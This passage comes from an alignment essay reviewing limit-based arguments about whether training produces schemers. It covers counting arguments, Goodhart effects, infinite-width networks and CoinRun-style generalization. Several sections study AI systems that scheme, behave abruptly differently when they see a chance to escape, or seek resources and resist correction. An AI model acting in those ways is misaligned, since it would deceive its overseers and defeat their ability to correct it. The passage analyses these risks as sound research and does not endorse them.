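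In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes and others defended a different kind of count. They argued that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions, because a simple function has many more of them. Weighting programs by length shows how this changes the addition example. Each answer in an arbitrary table takes about 14.3 bits, so all the arbitrary tables that fit D training examples have a combined weight of about

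2^(−14.3 × D)

If a program for addition takes 300 bits, its weight is 2^(−300). Arbitrary tables have more weight than addition when D is 10, but less once there are more than about 21 examples. With 992 examples, addition has about 2^13,900 times as much weight as the tables. The repaired count therefore predicts that the network will generalize.

The same calculation shows why overfitting and scheming differ. Each new example rules out nearly all the remaining arbitrary tables but no schemers. If a schemer starts with a thousand times the prior weight of an aligned system, that ratio is the same after a trillion examples. The success of ordinary generalization is therefore only indirect evidence against scheming.

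But the repaired argument depends on the actual weights, which nobody knows. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who shares Belrose and Pope's objection, argues that the relevant quantity is the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming. Researchers don't understand that space well enough to estimate the volume, and conclusions about Solomonoff induction don't necessarily apply to neural networks. Turner's criticism covers pretraining followed by light training on human feedback. He accepts that long training aimed at making a system agentic could well produce broad goals.

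Belrose and Pope suggest that the weights of real networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. They also argue that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would be poor at long chains of reasoning. This second argument is weaker for current models, which can write out their reasoning over many steps.

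The choice of weights is a general problem with arguments of this kind. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates it with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer depends on how one picks the chord:

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Choose two random endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
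| Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Choose a random midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

"Random system that fits the training data" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the system is chosen, just as "random chord" of a circle has none until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The parameterization and the order of limits are part of that specification, since both can change the function that a network learns.

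One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method unless someone built in very specific information. The essay's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. Strong selection can therefore make a rare property common. The disagreement is about whether training selects strongly enough for friendly goals, which can't be determined by counting the possible goals.

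### Does enough training produce a system that satisfies its objective?

People often describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent whose goal is to maximize reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the general form of this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. This assumption holds if the trained model's loss on the situations it will encounter in use is as low as any function could achieve.

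They argue that it almost never holds, using the split of error into approximation, estimation and optimization error. Networks can approximate a broad class of functions as closely as required only if they can be arbitrarily large. Real datasets are finite and often biased, and their examples aren't independent. Developers have limited compute and often stop training early on purpose. Removing all three errors would require capacity, data and training to grow without bound.

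If an argument takes more than one limit, the order of the limits may or may not matter. It doesn't matter under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but it does in linear regression without a penalty on large weights. The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers only one order.

Optimization error can be negative when measured on new data. In Montanari and Urbani's example of feature unlearning, stopping at the best moment gives a lower test error than finishing the run. The optimization error is then negative and cancels nearly all the estimation error. More training on a fixed dataset can therefore move a system away from its objective. Maier and colleagues treat each of the three errors as zero or positive, so in their argument a single nonzero error refutes the assumption.

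Even with this correction, the assumption is implausible, since exact cancellation is just as unlikely as three zeros. But a small violation may be harmless, depending on where the errors fall. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of inputs. Its average loss can be the same whether the mistakes are spread over many unimportant cases or happen every time in one dangerous situation that makes up 0.1% of its inputs.

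Maier and colleagues expect some failures to persist at any scale. Their example is an image model that learns to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears on another background. They argue partly that far more predictors fit a finite dataset than are optimal in the world. Belrose and Pope's objection also applies to this counting argument, and the insect example is better evidence.

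Even a system with no errors of this kind would satisfy only the objective its developers wrote down, which is an imperfect substitute for what they want. Maier and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write

measured objective = true goal + discrepancy

and cite results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on what happens under strong optimization. If extreme values of the discrepancy are rarer than extreme values of the true goal, more optimization keeps helping. If they are more common, optimization can become useless or harmful.

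The order of limits matters here as well. Suppose a developer picks the candidate with the highest measured score out of k candidates. Their true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the chance that a discrepancy exceeds x is (σ/x)², where σ sets the typical size of the discrepancies. The largest one is then about σ√k:

| Candidates | Best true value | Largest discrepancy, σ = 0.01 | Largest discrepancy, σ = 0.0001 |
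|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | about 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | about 6.4 | 1,000 | 10 |

With σ = 0.01, choosing from 100 candidates works well, but choosing from a million usually selects a candidate with a huge discrepancy and an ordinary true value. Selection becomes useless as the number of candidates goes to infinity at any fixed σ, but it finds the best candidate if σ goes to zero first. The outcome depends on whether developers improve their measure quickly enough as optimization gets stronger.

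Maier and colleagues think a harmful outcome is a plausible default, because human preferences are complex and the discrepancy can grow in many directions. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimization, such as early stopping or restricted capacity. To support such a strong conclusion, the three errors must be combined with the assumption about extreme discrepancies, which they say nobody can check in advance, and the assumption that capable agents tend to seek resources and resist correction.

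### Arguments from infinitely wide networks

Theories of infinite width are relevant to AI systems' goals because they describe limits on what training can create. If large models trained in the kernel regime, any internal mechanisms for planning or representing goals would have to exist in the random starting weights, and training could only change how much the output relied on them.

In 2021, contributors to the Alignment Forum website debated whether this picture is realistic. One argued that kernel models can't learn features, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance before training. Another was less sure that this was unlikely, because experiments had found that large random networks can contain smaller networks that perform as well as a trained one.

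Another objection was that useful features are often combinations of many neurons, so a feature might change during training even if no single neuron changes noticeably. The reply was that the only combinations that change are the few that line up with the network's output, which hardly helps on a different task.

The debate also covered work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who proposed that training resembles drawing all of a network's weights at random, again and again, until the network fits the training data. In their experiments, the functions that this procedure would find most often were largely the ones that gradient descent found most often. If they are right, a function that takes up a thousand times as much of weight space as another should be found by training about a thousand times as often, even if both take up a tiny fraction of it.

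This view would help the repaired counting argument, because the volume of weight space would then determine the outcome and the path of training would hardly matter. Hubinger cites it as evidence for low path dependence. But the mathematical result behind it is an upper bound, which shows that complicated functions take up little of weight space but not that every simple function takes up a lot. The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the second claim, because without it a schemer with a simple goal might still occupy a negligible volume.

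Sampling in this way also can't be equivalent to gradient descent under μP when the network is infinitely wide. Under the usual scaling, the sampled network differs from a random one only in its last layer, so it has learned no features, whereas gradient descent under μP does learn features at infinite width.

A defender of Mingard's view replied that feature learning mainly makes a network more compact, because a narrow network has to adjust every layer to represent the target at all, while a very wide one already contains enough random features. The critic answered that several procedures may fit the same examples but generalize differently. Vyas and colleagues found that trained networks improved faster with data than their kernels did, which supports the critic, but they didn't test random sampling itself.

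Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave a more practical reason not to rely on the kernel picture. The number of examples is large relative to the width, and taking many gradient steps is valuable, so one still has to deal with long optimization paths. Published figures for large models such as K2-Horizon 32B support his argument.

Christiano nevertheless considered the kernel regime useful as a test. Some alignment proposals assume that a network builds up its structure slowly, so that developers can guide it. He suggested checking that such methods also work when all the structure is present from the start and training changes the weights only slightly. Short fine-tuning runs can come close to this situation. If a model acquired goal-related mechanisms during pretraining, light fine-tuning might change when the model uses them without removing them.

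### Inputs that training never produces

Suppose two functions agree on every input that the training distribution can produce but differ on others. They have the same training loss on every dataset drawn from that distribution, and the same expected loss on new examples from it. A larger network can represent both, and more data or training steps can't create a difference in loss between them.

A small model of the CoinRun problem makes this concrete. A linear model has to predict the position of the coin from two inputs:

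prediction = w₁ × coin position + w₂ × position of the level's end

In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the two inputs are equal, and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent brings each to 0.5. In a new level with the coin at 1 and the end at 0, the model predicts 0.5, but the correct answer is 1.

This prediction stays at 0.5 with unlimited data and training. It also stays at 0.5 in a larger model that has m copies of each input, with a separate weight for every copy. But if the model has nine copies of the coin's position for each copy of the end's position, it predicts 0.9 at any size. The limits of N, D and T commute in both cases, but the prediction depends on the architecture.

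Including even a few levels with the coin elsewhere changes the outcome. Suppose a fraction q of the training levels have the coin at 1 or −1 and the end at 0, while the other levels have both at 1 or both at −1. For small q, the prediction for the new level after a training time t (steps multiplied by learning rate) is approximately

1 − 0.5 × e^(−qt/2)

At t = 1,000, the prediction is almost exactly 1 with q = 2%, but still 0.50 with q at one in a million. The model learns the right answer if training time goes to infinity at any fixed q above zero, but it never does if q goes to zero first. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that moving the coin in about 2% of episodes was enough to correct the real CoinRun agent.

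Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a similar effect of dataset size. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher loss than a complex one. After D examples, the theory gives approximately

log odds of the simple solution = (difference in complexity) × log D − (difference in loss) × D

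If the difference in complexity is 100 and the difference in loss is 0.001, the simple solution is more probable until about 1.4 million examples, after which the complex one is. If both have exactly the same loss, the loss term is zero and more data only strengthens the preference for the simple solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the intended behaviour may be the complex solution. The theorem is about Bayesian inference, and it is a hypothesis that gradient descent follows the same pattern.

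Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can still be predictable. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that performance in training predicts performance on fairly different test sets. Language models can also follow instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction training. These successes depend on the architecture, the optimizer and what the model learned in pretraining, so researchers have to study those factors directly.

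The training distribution may also change. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own data, training for more steps can bring in new inputs. Maier and colleagues add that a widely used system can change the world it operates in. A recommendation system, for example, changes what its users do. The situations that matter most may therefore not appear until after training.

| Argument | Ordering it needs | Does the conclusion survive another ordering? |
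|---|---|---|
| Problems that remain with unlimited data and compute are the hard ones | Compute first, then data | Yes for the best available method, but not for failures of one infinite algorithm |
| Most systems that fit the training data are schemers | Large capacity and long training on a fixed distribution | More data from that distribution don't weaken it, but it depends on weights that nobody has measured |
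| Enough training produces a system that satisfies its objective | Capacity, data and steps all unlimited | Not with steps first on noisy data, and never exactly at finite size |
| Any machinery for goals must exist in the initial weights | Width first, under NTK scaling | No for pretraining, because networks learn features, but a version may hold for light fine-tuning |
| A low enough loss determines behaviour on inputs that training never produces | None is sufficient | No, because the architecture, initialization and optimizer also determine it |
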